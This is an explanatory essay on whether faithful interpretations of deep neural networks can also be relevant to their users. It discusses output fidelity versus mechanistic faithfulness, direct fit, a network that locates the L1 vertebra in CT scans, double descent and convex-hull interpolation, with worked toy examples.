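# Accuracy and relevance in the interpretation of deep neural networks

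## What makes an interpretation of a network accurate, and what makes it relevant?

An interpretation of a deep neural network is an account, in words, pictures or formulas, of what the network has learned or how it reaches its outputs. Most researchers also call this an "explanation". People need such accounts because a network comes with no statement of the rules it follows, even when every number inside it can be inspected. Elton (2020), in *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*, argued that for deep networks the accuracy of an explanation and its relevance to users trade off against each other. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what "accuracy" and "relevance" mean, and researchers use both words in more than one sense.

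### Networks, training and the demand for explanations

A network is a long calculation made of many small, similar steps. In a network that a bank uses to decide on loans, for example, numbers describing an applicant (income, debts, age, address) pass through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the results and passes the total to the next layer, often after replacing a negative total with zero. The last layer gives the output, such as the probability that the applicant will repay. A network is called deep if it has many layers.

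Training sets a network's weights automatically. It typically starts from random weights, runs the network on past cases with known answers, and repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the errors. The layers come to represent patterns that no programmer wrote down. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the early layers of an image network might detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects.

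A model has exact fit, which statisticians call "interpolation", when it reproduces every training example without error. In local interpolation, the model handles a new case by blending the answers of nearby training cases, without a rule that covers them all. A model can have exact fit without any local interpolation. For example, if the training points lie on a straight line, the formula for that line fits every point and handles new cases without using nearby ones.

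People want explanations for different reasons, one of which is to catch errors that a good test score would hide. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) describes a model trained on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who was likely to die within 60 days, so that a hospital could give those patients priority. The model was simpler than a deep network, and people could plot and read its parts one at a time. The researchers found that it had learned to associate asthma with a *lower* risk of death. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals had treated asthma patients aggressively and the treatment worked. But a hospital that used the model to set priorities would have given asthma patients lower priority.

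The law sometimes entitles a person to an explanation. In Austria, a mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the procedure "actually applied", and how. Disclosing the algorithm would not suffice, because an algorithm is not concise or intelligible enough. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how much different data would have changed the result.

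### Three standards for an interpretation

Much of the vocabulary for judging such explanations comes from the journal version of *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning* (2019), by W. James Murdoch, Chandan Singh, Karl Kumbier, Reza Abbasi-Asl and Bin Yu. Their framework has three standards.

*Predictive accuracy* is how well the model itself captures the relationships in the data. Practitioners usually measure it on cases held back from training. Those cases have to resemble the population of interest, since a model that does well on one hospital's patients may do badly on another's. If predictive accuracy is poor, an interpretation of the model is unlikely to reveal much about the world.

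*Descriptive accuracy* is the degree to which an interpretation "objectively captures the relationships learned" by the model. In the pneumonia case, "asthma lowers the risk" was a descriptively accurate account of a model that had learned a dangerous relationship.

An interpretation has *relevancy* if it "provides insight for a particular audience into a chosen domain problem". Murdoch and colleagues give an example from genomics, where a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different interpretation of the same model. They don't say what each would want, but if the model predicts disease from gene activity, the patient might ask what her own result is based on, and the doctor whether it affects treatment. The biologist might want to know which genes act together, and the statistician whether the pattern would hold in a slightly different sample. The answers can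 differ widely, but they must be consistent because they describe the same model. So it makes little sense to call an interpretation relevant without naming an audience and a question. Singh, Ha and Yu (2021) make the same point when they restate the framework for deep networks in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*.

In this framework, predictive accuracy can conflict with descriptive accuracy. A simple model can serve as its own interpretation. One model for predicting strokes, learned from the records of 12,586 patients, consists of seven if-then statements that a caregiver can read in a minute. On complicated data such as images, models that simple may predict badly, and the models that predict well are hard to describe. Practitioners face this trade-off "often" according to the preprint and "sometimes" according to the journal version. Relevancy helps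 them decide which kind of accuracy to favour. Someone auditing a model for fairness may care more about descriptive accuracy than someone who only wants better predictions.

The contrast between descriptive accuracy and relevancy is Elton's own, but it is a natural one for deep networks. Researchers mostly interpret a network after training, when its predictive accuracy is already fixed, so descriptive accuracy and relevancy are the only two of the three standards they can still improve.

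### Matching the outputs and matching the mechanism

"Capturing what the model has learned" can mean two things. *Output fidelity* is how closely an interpretation reproduces the model's outputs, regardless of what happens inside the model. *Mechanistic faithfulness* is how closely it matches the model's internal computation. Authors use different names for these. Guidotti and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, define "fidelity" as success in imitating a model, which is the output sense. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the two behavioural and explanatory faithfulness. The 2019 definition of descriptive accuracy allows either meaning. Elton reads it in the output sense and uses "mechanistic explanation" separately for accounts of what happens inside the model.

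The bank example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose the bank's model refuses everyone who lives in the north of the city and approves everyone else, and that every applicant from the north earns less than €30,000 while every other applicant earns more. An analyst who sees only the decisions concludes that the model refuses anyone earning less than €30,000. This rule agrees with the model on every applicant in the files, so its output fidelity is perfect, but the model doesn't use income. Under the rule, a refused applicant who gets a raise to €35,000 and applies again should be approved, but the model will refuse her again if she still lives in the north. The rule therefore gives her the wrong answer about what would have changed the result, which the Court thought a customer might need to know.

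Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, proved the general point with an example of the same shape. Write $B$ for the model, $E$ for the interpretation and $p$ for the population from which cases $x$ come. Fidelity is then

$$1 - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\,[\ell(E(x),B(x))],$$

where, in the simplest version, $\ell$ is 1 when the two disagree and 0 when they agree. That makes fidelity the share of cases on which they agree. Now let each case consist of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that are always equal in the population. The model outputs 1 when $x_2 \geq 0$, and the interpretation outputs 1 when $x_1 \geq 0$. They never disagree, and they use entirely different inputs. The $p$ in the formula matters here. Fidelity always belongs to some population, and the applicant with the raise has stepped outside the one on which the analyst checked the rule.

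Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested how such explanations affect people's trust. They built a bail model from readable rules that used race and gender, then wrote three explanations of it with fidelities between 97.3% and 98.9%. Each of 41 law students saw either the model or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Of those who saw the model, 9.1% said yes, compared with 88% of those who saw an explanation that replaced race and gender with earlier jail terms and missed court dates. Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are coarse, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

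An approximation can also rely on a feature that the original model doesn't use. American courts use a proprietary system called COMPAS to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects that this doesn't follow, because COMPAS may use only features like age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data.

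Changing one input at a time would show that the analyst's loan rule is wrong, because raising only an applicant's income doesn't change the model's answer. But an interpretation can identify the right inputs and still be wrong about the steps the model takes. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a paper on when one language model can stand in for another, therefore treats agreement on outputs, on which inputs matter, and on internal mechanisms as three separate tests, each stricter than the one before. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting, where many algorithms produce the same ordered list through quite different steps.

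Olah's example is a tiny network that computes absolute values. It needs two neurons for each number, because $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, where ReLU replaces negatives with zero. Olah trained a transcoder on this network. A transcoder is a substitute for a layer, trained to reproduce the layer's outputs with as few active units as possible. On ordinary data, the transcoder recovered almost exactly the two-neuron solution. When a single data point made up 5% of the training data, it added a unit just for that point, which the network itself doesn't have. An unfaithful tool can therefore make a network that applies a general rule look as if it had memorised an example, which matters when the question is whether networks follow rules or rely on stored cases. Olah presents the note as preliminary, and found that also training the transcoder to match how the layer's outputs respond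 to small changes in its inputs essentially removed the extra unit in this toy case. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a related failure in another toy network, where the tool replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that produced the same behaviour. The evidence that this also happens in real language models is preliminary.

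The usual test of mechanistic faithfulness is to change the part of the network that the interpretation singles out and see whether the output changes as predicted. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, ran this test on a network that recognises handwritten digits. Their method assigns each neuron a strength for or against each digit. For every digit except 1, reversing the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against the correct digit always made the network abandon it. Pushing the network towards a particular wrong digit is harder, and worked about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits. These results suggest that an interpretation can be more or less mechanistically faithful.

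A model's mechanism matters in practice because it determines where the model will fail. For example, Elton and colleagues trained a network to find the L1 vertebra in CT scans. A radiologist finds L1 by working down the spine to the last vertebra with ribs attached and taking the next one. The network was brittle, which led Elton to suspect that it used a cruder method, such as picking the bright object just above the kidneys. The two methods would presumably give the same answer on most scans.

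Mechanistic faithfulness measures only how well an interpretation describes the model. Hornischer and Leitgeb draw a triangle between network, interpretation and reality, and treat the match between interpretation and reality as a separate requirement, which they call correctness. The philosophical paper *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) considers a model whose outputs match a phenomenon perfectly and an explanation that describes the model perfectly. The explanation could still be false of how the phenomenon works, because neither match depends on the phenomenon's internal structure. A doctor who wants to know about asthma, rather than about the pneumonia model, needs evidence from outside the model.

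### Relevant, understandable, convincing

The meaning of relevancy also varies between sources. For Elton, a relevant explanation uses terms that users can understand and that matter to them. *Two-step pragmatic subgroup discovery for heterogeneous treatment effects analyses*, a medical-statistics paper that adopts the 2019 framework, takes relevancy to mean presentation that decision-makers can reasonably understand. The original definition requires insight into a problem. This is more demanding in one respect, because an explanation can be understandable without giving insight. The analyst's loan rule is in plain words that any customer can follow, but it gives the refused applicant no insight because it is wrong about why the bank refused her. The original definition is less demanding in another respect, because it does not require that every user understand the explanation. The full algorithm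 in the Austrian case might be no use to the customer and exactly what an engineer looking for a fault would ask for.

A relevant interpretation is also different from a convincing one. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "plausibility" for how convincing an interpretation is to people, and warn against confusing it with faithfulness. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences. The bail explanation that persuaded most of the law students who saw it was plausible but unfaithful.

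Relevancy is hard to measure, and Murdoch and colleagues found no consensus on how to do it. They think the strongest evidence that an interpretation is relevant is that someone has used it to solve a problem in their own field. Their example is a method that extracts combinations of genes from a trained model, giving biologists candidates for further experiments. The common alternative is to ask people to perform a task with the interpretation, such as rating how much they trust the model's predictions. These people are often crowdworkers hired online, and a crowdworker's opinion of a heat map over a chest scan is weak evidence of how useful it would be to a radiologist.

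## Why might a faithful account of an interpolating network be of little use?

Elton's argument that accuracy and relevance conflict starts from a claim about how networks handle inputs they haven't met before. At full strength, it goes like this:

1. Deep networks trained on complex real-world data generalise by local interpolation, and not by extracting a few general rules.
2. A faithful account of local interpolation has to cite many training cases, along with the many small features of the input that make one case count as near another.
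3. People who use a network need a few general statements, in terms that they understand and care about.
4. So the more faithfully an account describes the network, the less it tells those people.

Elton cites double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as networks grow, as evidence that networks interpolate. Neuroscience provides a fuller picture of what an interpolating network does.

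### Direct fit

In *Direct-fit to nature*, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue that brains and artificial networks both learn by what they call direct fit, in which a huge number of parameters are fitted to a huge number of examples without modeling the process that produced the examples. They compare this with evolution, which produced wings without any understanding of flight.

Hasson and colleagues begin with a diagram familiar from introductory statistics, in which noisy data points lie around a parabola. A model that is too simple misses the bend. A model with too many parameters hits every point, noise included, and swings wildly in between. The formula for a parabola, $y = \theta_0 + \theta_1 x + \theta_2 x^2$, has only three parameters and fits the underlying curve. Students learn from this to prefer models with few parameters. Hasson and colleagues think the lesson holds only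 when data are scarce and come from a narrow range. With dense data, and some constraint that keeps the curve from swinging, a very large model can predict new points as well as the parabola does, as long as those points fall within the region that the training examples span. They call this region the interpolation zone. The large model fails outside it, while the parabola keeps working as long as the data follow it.

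Hasson and colleagues demonstrated this with a network of 902 neurons and about 180,600 weights. They trained it on 10,000 noisy points from a sine wave, with $x$ between −5 and 5, and tested it on values from −15 to 15. Its predictions lay on the true curve between −5 and 5 but were poor outside that range, where the formula for a sine wave would still have been right. They then changed the data so that the points outside the original range followed a path generated by a random walk. The same network, retrained on 30,000 points from the whole range, predicted new points accurately. The sine formula would now have failed over most of the range, and no other simple formula would have worked. They think the real world is usually more like this second case.

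Hasson and colleagues' main real-world example is FaceNet, a face-recognition network with 140 million parameters. It reduces the 145,200 numbers that make up an image to 128, so that pictures of the same person end up close together. Its developers trained it on 200 million images of 8 million people, and it can tell apart people who weren't among them. On the direct-fit view, it can do this because the training faces are so varied and densely packed that almost any new face falls somewhere between them. If the training set contained only Western faces, the network would do badly on East Asian ones, much as people do with kinds of faces they rarely see. Nobody gave the network a rule for telling faces apart, and they think it is a mistake to expect to find one inside.

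These examples are good evidence of where networks fail, but weaker evidence of how they succeed. Many methods fail outside the range of their data even though they don't blend neighbouring cases inside it. A polynomial with many terms, for example, goes badly wrong beyond the last point, although each of its coefficients depends on the whole data set. So the sine-wave network could be doing something other than local interpolation between −5 and 5. Hasson and colleagues accept that someone who probed the network might find a representation that resembles a sine function, but they call it a byproduct of the training data, which the network doesn't use to extrapolate. That may be so, but a faithful account would still have to mention a rule that the network applies only within a limited range.

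Later work in the direct-fit tradition also suggests that short, general descriptions of a fitted network are possible. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) used video from head-mounted cameras to train networks that had no built-in knowledge of objects, then tested them on 16 new objects that combined four shapes with four colours. The networks represented objects of the same colour as similar before training, but afterwards all but the smallest represented objects of the same shape as similar. The change also occurred in networks trained on 80,000 simulated views of a chamber containing a single rotating object, but not when the researchers restricted the variety of views. The description "it groups objects by shape" is easy to understand and holds for objects the network has never seen, but it falls well short of a mechanistic account because it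 doesn't explain how the network does the grouping.

In a later 2020 paper, *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, Elton contrasts interpolation with scientific theories, which can be right about things that nobody has observed. Einstein's theory predicted the bending of starlight by the sun before anyone had measured it. By contrast, a model that Elton's group had trained on explosives and propellants predicted that a sugar molecule would have a high explosive energy. Chris Olah had speculated that networks would start to form "crisp abstractions" as they grew. Elton found this questionable, because many of the features that networks had learned by then were brittle and not crisp. If large networks do form crisp abstractions, a faithful account of them could be fairly short.

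### Five points on a parabola

A model small enough to work through by hand shows why a faithful account might be unwelcome. Suppose the training data are the squares of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the five answers are 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16. The model joins neighbouring points with straight lines. For an input $x$ between two neighbouring whole numbers $n$ and $n+1$, it gives

$$f(x) = (n+1-x)\,n^2 + (x-n)\,(n+1)^2.$$

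At 2.5, this is half the answer for case 2 plus half the answer for case 3, or 6.5. The true square is 6.25. For inputs above 4, the model continues its last line, which rises by 7 for each increase of 1 in the input. At 6 it gives 30, but the true square is 36.

Someone who asks what this model does would probably like to hear that it squares its input. Within the range of the data, that is nearly right. The gap between the model and the true square is

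$$f(x) - x^2 = (x-n)(n+1-x),$$

which is zero at the training points and never more than 0.25, halfway between them. But the model contains nothing that squares a number. One way to see this is to corrupt one of the training cases, by recording the answer for 3 as 10 instead of 9. The prediction at 2.5 goes up to 7, and the prediction at 1.5 doesn't move. Nobody who thought of the model as a squaring rule would expect an error to spread exactly that far and no further.

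More data make the conflict worse. With training points every 0.1 from 0 to 4, the squaring rule differs from the network's output by at most 0.0025, so its output fidelity is a hundred times better by that measure. It is no closer to the mechanism, which still joins neighbouring points with straight lines. A complete list of the cases that the model relies on has grown from 5 entries to 41. The prediction at 6 has improved only to 31.8, and adding more points between 0 and 4 could not raise it above 32.

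The account also gets longer as the number of inputs grows. With one input, two neighbouring cases determine the output. The same kind of flat blend takes three cases with two inputs, and 129 cases with 128 inputs. FaceNet doesn't literally work like this, but the arithmetic shows how quickly a faithful list of the cases behind an output could become unreadable. In the toy example, it is obvious why 2 and 3 are the neighbours of 2.5. In a scan or a photograph, nearness depends on the features the network has learned, which may be small patches of texture or brightness that have no name, and a full account would have to describe those as well.

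Elton's argument applies more strongly to accounts of an entire network than to accounts of single decisions, unless each decision also depends on many cases. In the example, describing the whole model takes a table, but describing any one of its predictions takes only two cases, and people often accept explanations like "this is halfway between these two earlier cases."

### The L1 vertebra

Elton's own example is a network that finds the L1 vertebra. Doctors commonly measure bone density at L1, so a program that reads thousands of scans has to find the same bone every time. Elton, Sandfort and colleagues hoped that a network could learn to use landmarks much as radiologists do, and they describe the results in *Accurately identifying vertebral levels in large datasets* (2020).

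With 44 training scans, the best network found L1 in 70% of the test scans. In about 15% it marked the vertebra above, T12 (the lowest in the chest), and in about 5% it marked the vertebra below, L2. A network that located the lowest rib and moved down one vertebra shouldn't make these mistakes in an ordinary spine. The team then tried to steer the network towards the radiologist's method by training it to mark T12 and its ribs as well. With only 22 training scans, this raised accuracy from 40% to as much as 73%, but the remaining errors still tended to be one vertebra too high, and the team gave the approach up. Training on more data worked better, and with 249 scans the network made only one mistake on 40 test scans (98% accuracy). But accuracy didn't rise steadily (it was 88% with 189 scans and 77% with 215), and the larger training sets also relied on rougher, machine-made outlines of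 the bone, so the figures don't isolate the effect of quantity.

A radiologist would want the explanation "it takes the first vertebra below the ribs", but that explanation is false if Elton was right to suspect that the network relied on a bright object near the kidneys. The true explanation would describe patterns of brightness and their rough position, which would tell the radiologist very little about how to identify a vertebra.

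We can't tell from the test score which method the network used. Elton and colleagues cite estimates that about 8% of people have stunted or missing twelfth ribs and about 1% have a thirteenth vertebra with ribs. A set of 40 scans would probably include only three or four such spines, too few to distinguish the two methods.

Newer research on the spine shows that the radiologist's rule isn't always right. *CTSpinoPelvic1K* (Schwing, Schehr and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 1,242 scans in which Schinz and colleagues compared several ways of labelling the border between chest and lower back. Labels based on the shape of the bones agreed with the anatomy of the nerves in every case, while rules based on counting or on ribs agreed in 92.6% to 97.2%. So a network that departs from the textbook method isn't necessarily using a worse one.

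The other complication is that a method based on local cues can have a short description. Elton and colleagues thought that vertebrae look too alike for a program to classify one easily from a close crop. But Schwing and colleagues told T12 from L1 by shape alone, with 97.3% accuracy over 1,485 vertebrae, using a weighted formula with eleven inputs: five measurements of the bone and six ratios between them. This doesn't show what Elton's network did, but it means that a network could, in principle, ignore the ribs entirely and still have a faithful description that fits on an index card, in terms any radiologist knows.

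The best recent system, described in *VERIDAH* (Möller, Schoen and colleagues, 2026), partly supports the direct-fit view. It labelled every vertebra correctly in 99% of the people in its CT test set, compared with 77% or 78% for an earlier method. It also recognised 96% of spines with an unusual number of chest vertebrae, but only 26% after it was retrained with labels that gave everyone twelve, as one would expect if networks mostly handle what their examples cover. However, the network is only part of the system. It looks at one vertebra at a time, with its neighbours in view, and a hand-written procedure then finds the most plausible sequence of labels, subject to rules such as "T6 can't come before T5". Without that procedure, the system labelled only 73% of the CT spines entirely correctly. The procedure does the counting, and it is easy to explain because engineers wrote it.

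### Which accuracy, and useful to whom

Elton takes "descriptively accurate" to mean output fidelity, which is narrower than the definition by Murdoch and colleagues. But the claim about interpolation concerns mechanism, and it doesn't by itself create a conflict between output fidelity and relevance. The squaring rule, for example, is short, clear and accurate to within 0.25. Output fidelity requires a long description when the data have no short pattern, as in the random walk of Hasson and colleagues, and this is true whether or not the model interpolates. Elton's argument is therefore strongest when "accurate" means faithful to the mechanism.

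Elton's own abstract also became less categorical between the paper's second version and its sixth. In the sixth, it is "often possible" to approximate a network's input-output behaviour with a few understandable rules, and double descent "suggests" that such rules don't capture the mechanism. On that wording, a short rule can be accurate about outputs, and some networks might even work by one on some tasks. The remaining claim is about how networks typically work when their training data are complicated.

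There is good evidence that users often need brief interpretations. Genomics data sets can have thousands or millions of variables. Murdoch and colleagues describe how analysts in the field limit the number of interactions a model reports, so that biologists have a manageable list of candidates for their next experiments. They also accept that a modestly accurate interpretation can be useful if someone checks it by other means, such as a further experiment.

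But not everyone needs a short list of general statements. Elton also holds that only mechanistic explanations help with robustness and trust, so a faithful account is relevant to anyone deciding when to rely on the network. Suppose the L1 network really does find L1 by detecting a bright object above the kidneys. Knowing this would be useless to a student learning to find L1, but very useful to an engineer deciding whether the network is safe for patients who have lost a kidney. A radiologist might have both aims. So faithfulness conflicts with relevance for people who want to learn about the subject, such as anatomy, but it needn't for people who want to know about the model.

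Hasson and colleagues offer a different kind of short account. They call networks "glass boxes" rather than black boxes, because their builders know the architecture, the learning rule and the objective, and can read every weight. In their view, those few design choices explain a network as variation and selection explain an animal. This is a reasonable answer for a neuroscientist who wants to know what sort of thing a network is, but it doesn't help a radiologist who wants to know why the network marked a particular vertebra, because the answer would be the same for every vertebra in every scan.

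An interpolating network is unreliable outside the range of its training data, a fact that is brief, faithful to the model and useful to almost everyone. Elton proposed a network that explains its own decisions, and also a "warning light" that comes on when an input falls outside the training range. One simple version draws the smallest convex boundary around the training inputs, after reducing the number of dimensions if the inputs are as large as images. For the five-point model, the boundary runs from 0 to 4. The light would stay off at 2.5, where the model is wrong by 0.25, and come on at 6, where it is wrong by 6.

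## Does double descent show that networks work by interpolating?

Elton's main evidence that networks interpolate is double descent, which researchers have reproduced many times. But it occurs both in models that learn a general rule and in models that don't, so we can't tell from double descent alone which kind a network is.

### Why the error falls twice

In the textbook account, test error descends only once. As models grow, bias (error from missing real patterns) falls, but variance (error from depending on the particular training examples) rises. Test error therefore follows a U-shaped curve, and a statistician should choose the model at the bottom.

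Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, followed the curve to larger models. In their clearest experiment, they trained a simple network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Its first layer had fixed random weights, so training only set the weight given to each of that layer's outputs, or features. With few features, test error followed the usual U-shaped curve. With 10,000 features, as many as there were training images, the network fitted the training set exactly but classified new images very badly. As the number of features rose further, test error fell again, eventually to below the lowest point of the U.

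Simple algebra explains the peak. To fit every example exactly, the weights must solve one equation per example, with one unknown per feature. If there are fewer features than examples, an exact solution usually doesn't exist, and training can only fit the examples approximately. If the numbers are equal, there is usually exactly one solution. It has to reproduce every mislabelled or odd example, which often requires huge weights whose effects cancel out on the training examples but not on other inputs.

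With more features than examples, there are infinitely many exact solutions. If gradient descent, the usual step-by-step method of training, starts from zero, it finds the one with the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares. Adding a feature can't make this smallest solution larger, because the old solution is still available with the new weight set to zero. Smaller weights tend to mean smoother curves. When Belkin and colleagues fitted ten points with 40 features, the overall size of the weights, adjusted for the number of features, was about 695. With 4,000 features it was about 159, and the curve was visibly smoother. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 account of deep-learning theory, describes this in older terms, attributing double descent mostly to variance, which can explode near the threshold and shrink again beyond it.

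Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same pattern in modern networks. They trained versions of ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, after replacing 15% of the labels with random ones. Test error peaked at the size where the network could only just fit its training set. Without the random labels, the peak often flattened into a plateau, although it remained on a harder image collection and in translation models. A larger training set is harder to fit, so it moves the peak towards larger models. As a result, some translation models did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000. Test error could also fall, rise and fall again as a single large network trained.

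Nakkiran and colleagues suspected that at the threshold only one model fits the training data, and bad labels ruin its overall shape, while beyond the threshold many models fit and training somehow finds a good one. They left the mechanism in deep networks as an open question. Elton goes further and infers a mechanism from the double descent curve.

Some successful networks may not be past the threshold. ImageNet has about a million images in a thousand classes, and Belkin and colleagues estimated that fitting it exactly might take a billion parameters, more than many image networks of the time had. Large language models also often have too few parameters to fit their data exactly. Nor is an exact fit always desirable. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Ranade and Sahai (2026) constructed a linear problem in which, for a range of training-set sizes, a predictor built from the training examples can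 do well on new cases only if it fits its training data worse than a predictor that always answers zero.

### Exact fit, the convex hull and local blending

Besides exact fit and local interpolation, "interpolation" has a third meaning in this debate. In this sense, predicting a new case is interpolation if the case lies within the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training points, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. The hull of three points on a page, for example, is a triangle.

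Elton moves between all three senses of "interpolation", starting from the fact that networks fit each training point, then describing their computations as local and similar to finding nearest neighbours, and concluding that they can't extrapolate. Double descent is evidence about exact fit, since the threshold is the point where exact fit becomes possible. Whether new cases lie in the convex hull of the training data and whether the model blends neighbours are separate questions.

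Elton also remarks that double descent seems to be universal in machine learning. This makes it weaker evidence for local interpolation, because machine learning methods work in very different ways. Belkin and colleagues found double descent in random forests, which average the answers of many decision trees. A decision tree is a very local method, since it sorts cases into small groups and gives a new case the typical answer of its group. But linear models, which apply one formula to every case, also show double descent.

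There is somewhat better evidence that large networks fit their data *smoothly*, as Elton says. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) measured how sharply a network's output changes as its input changes, and found that this sharpness rises and falls with test error. But smoothness doesn't show that a network works by piecing together neighbouring cases, since a straight line is also smooth and isn't made that way.

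### Most new images lie outside the hull

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, took the hull definition literally and asked how often new cases satisfy it. If one draws $N$ training points at random from a ball in $d$ dimensions, then for large $d$ a new point will almost certainly fall outside their hull unless $N$ is larger than about

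$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}.$$

At 100 dimensions that is already about 11 trillion points. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and the training set has 50,000 photographs.

Balestriero and colleagues tested whether new images fall inside the hull of the training images after a trained network has transformed them. They used a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, which represents each image by 512 numbers. When they kept 10 of those numbers, chosen at random, 90% of ImageNet test images were in the hull. With 20 numbers, 26% were in the hull, and with 30, 1% were. They concluded that above about 100 dimensions, interpolation in this sense almost never happens.

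This refutes the idea that networks predict well because new cases fall inside the hull. It also refutes the claim that networks can't extrapolate, if extrapolating means leaving the hull, because image classifiers do that on nearly every image and are usually right. The simple version of Elton's warning light would therefore be on for nearly every image, unless its designers reduced the number of dimensions to ten or so.

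The result isn't evidence against exact fit, which Balestriero and colleagues explicitly set aside, or against local interpolation. If training points are spaced closely around a circle, a new point on the circle between two of them lies just outside their convex hull, because the hull's sides are straight. A model that blends the answers for the two nearest training points will still do well there. The centre of the circle is inside the hull but far from every training point, so the same model may do badly there. Test images seem to be a little like the new point on the circle. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that CIFAR-10 test images lie outside the hull, but only by about 27% of its diameter. Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Over-parameterization*, found that they are still outside the hull in a space of 64 features that a network had learned.

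Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that Balestriero and colleagues had looked for interpolation in the wrong space. He trained small networks on digits and on CIFAR-10, and found that compressing the activity of their last 128 hidden neurons to eight numbers, and sometimes four, left accuracy almost unchanged. In the compressed space, nearly all test images were inside the hull. This is a weaker rebuttal than it seems, because Balestriero and colleagues had already shown that popular compression methods can put points inside a hull even when all of them started outside. Whether a case counts as interpolation therefore depends heavily on the compression method.

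Bonnasse-Gahot's other finding bears more directly on Elton's claim. In a 16-number version of the space, about half of the test images were in the hull, so they could be compared with those outside. Being inside didn't reliably predict whether the network would classify an image correctly. Being close to a training image mostly did, and the effect was stronger in better networks. This fits local interpolation but doesn't establish it, because images far from all training images are often strange, such as a badly drawn 7, and a model that had learned a perfectly general description of a 7 might misclassify those too. The finding does suggest that a warning light should be based on distance to the training data, not on whether an image is in the hull.

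### A polynomial that fits everything and still finds the line

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that none of this behaviour is unique to networks. Physicists described double descent in simple models as early as 1989, and Wilson reproduces it with linear models. Elton also cites the discovery that networks can memorise random labels. Wilson shows that a Gaussian process, a much older statistical method, can fit CIFAR-10 exactly with many of its labels altered and still classify new images reasonably well.

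Wilson's explanation is inductive bias, a learner's preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The main example is a polynomial of order 150,

$$f(x,w) = \sum_{j=0}^{150} w_j x^j,$$

trained to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -\log p(y \mid f(x,w)) + \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1.$$

The first term is large when the polynomial fits the data badly. The second penalizes the coefficients, and since $\gamma^j$ grows with $j$, it penalizes a coefficient on a high power of $x$ more than an equal one on a low power. The polynomial can use all 151 coefficients, but training will use those on high powers only where those on low powers fail to fit the data.

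Suppose the training data are five points on the line $y = 2x + 1$, at $x = 0, 1, 2, 3$ and $4$. Infinitely many polynomials fit them all. For any number $c$, the polynomial

$$2x + 1 + c\,x(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)(x-4)$$

passes through every point, because the added product is zero at each of them. With $c = 1$ it gives about 7.4 at $x = 2.5$, where the line gives 6, and 30,261 at $x = 10$, where the line gives 21. The penalty settles which of these polynomials wins. If it applies only from the $x^2$ term upwards, the straight line costs nothing and every other exact fit costs something, so training recovers the line. (Wilson's formula also penalises the first two coefficients, which makes the result approximate.)

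A nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the answer of the closest training case, also fits the same five points exactly. But at $x = 2.4$ it gives 5, the answer for 2, when the line gives 5.8. At $x = 10$, far outside the hull, it gives 9, while the polynomial is still right. So two learners can fit the same data exactly when one has found the general rule and the other has only stored cases. Noisy labels increase the difference between them. As Ranade and Sahai note, the error of a nearest-neighbour rule then approaches about twice the lowest that any method could achieve, because the rule copies each wrong label to the cases around it.

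A model's outputs aren't always enough to distinguish a rule from a patchwork. The join-the-dots model from the parabola example would reproduce this line perfectly, even at 10, if it extended its last segment. Corrupting the answer for 0 would still distinguish it from the polynomial. The join-the-dots model would change only below 1, but the polynomial would change almost everywhere, because two different polynomials of order 150 can agree on at most 150 inputs.

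Wilson's polynomial can also fit pure noise, which contains no rule to find, so the only faithful description of the result is the list of coefficients. The same learner, with the same penalty, can therefore end up with a short rule or with none, depending on the data. Elton restricts the claim to networks trained on complex real-world data, which may contain few short rules. Evidence for that narrower claim has to come from the data and the trained network, because the double-descent curve would look much the same whether or not the network had learned a short rule.

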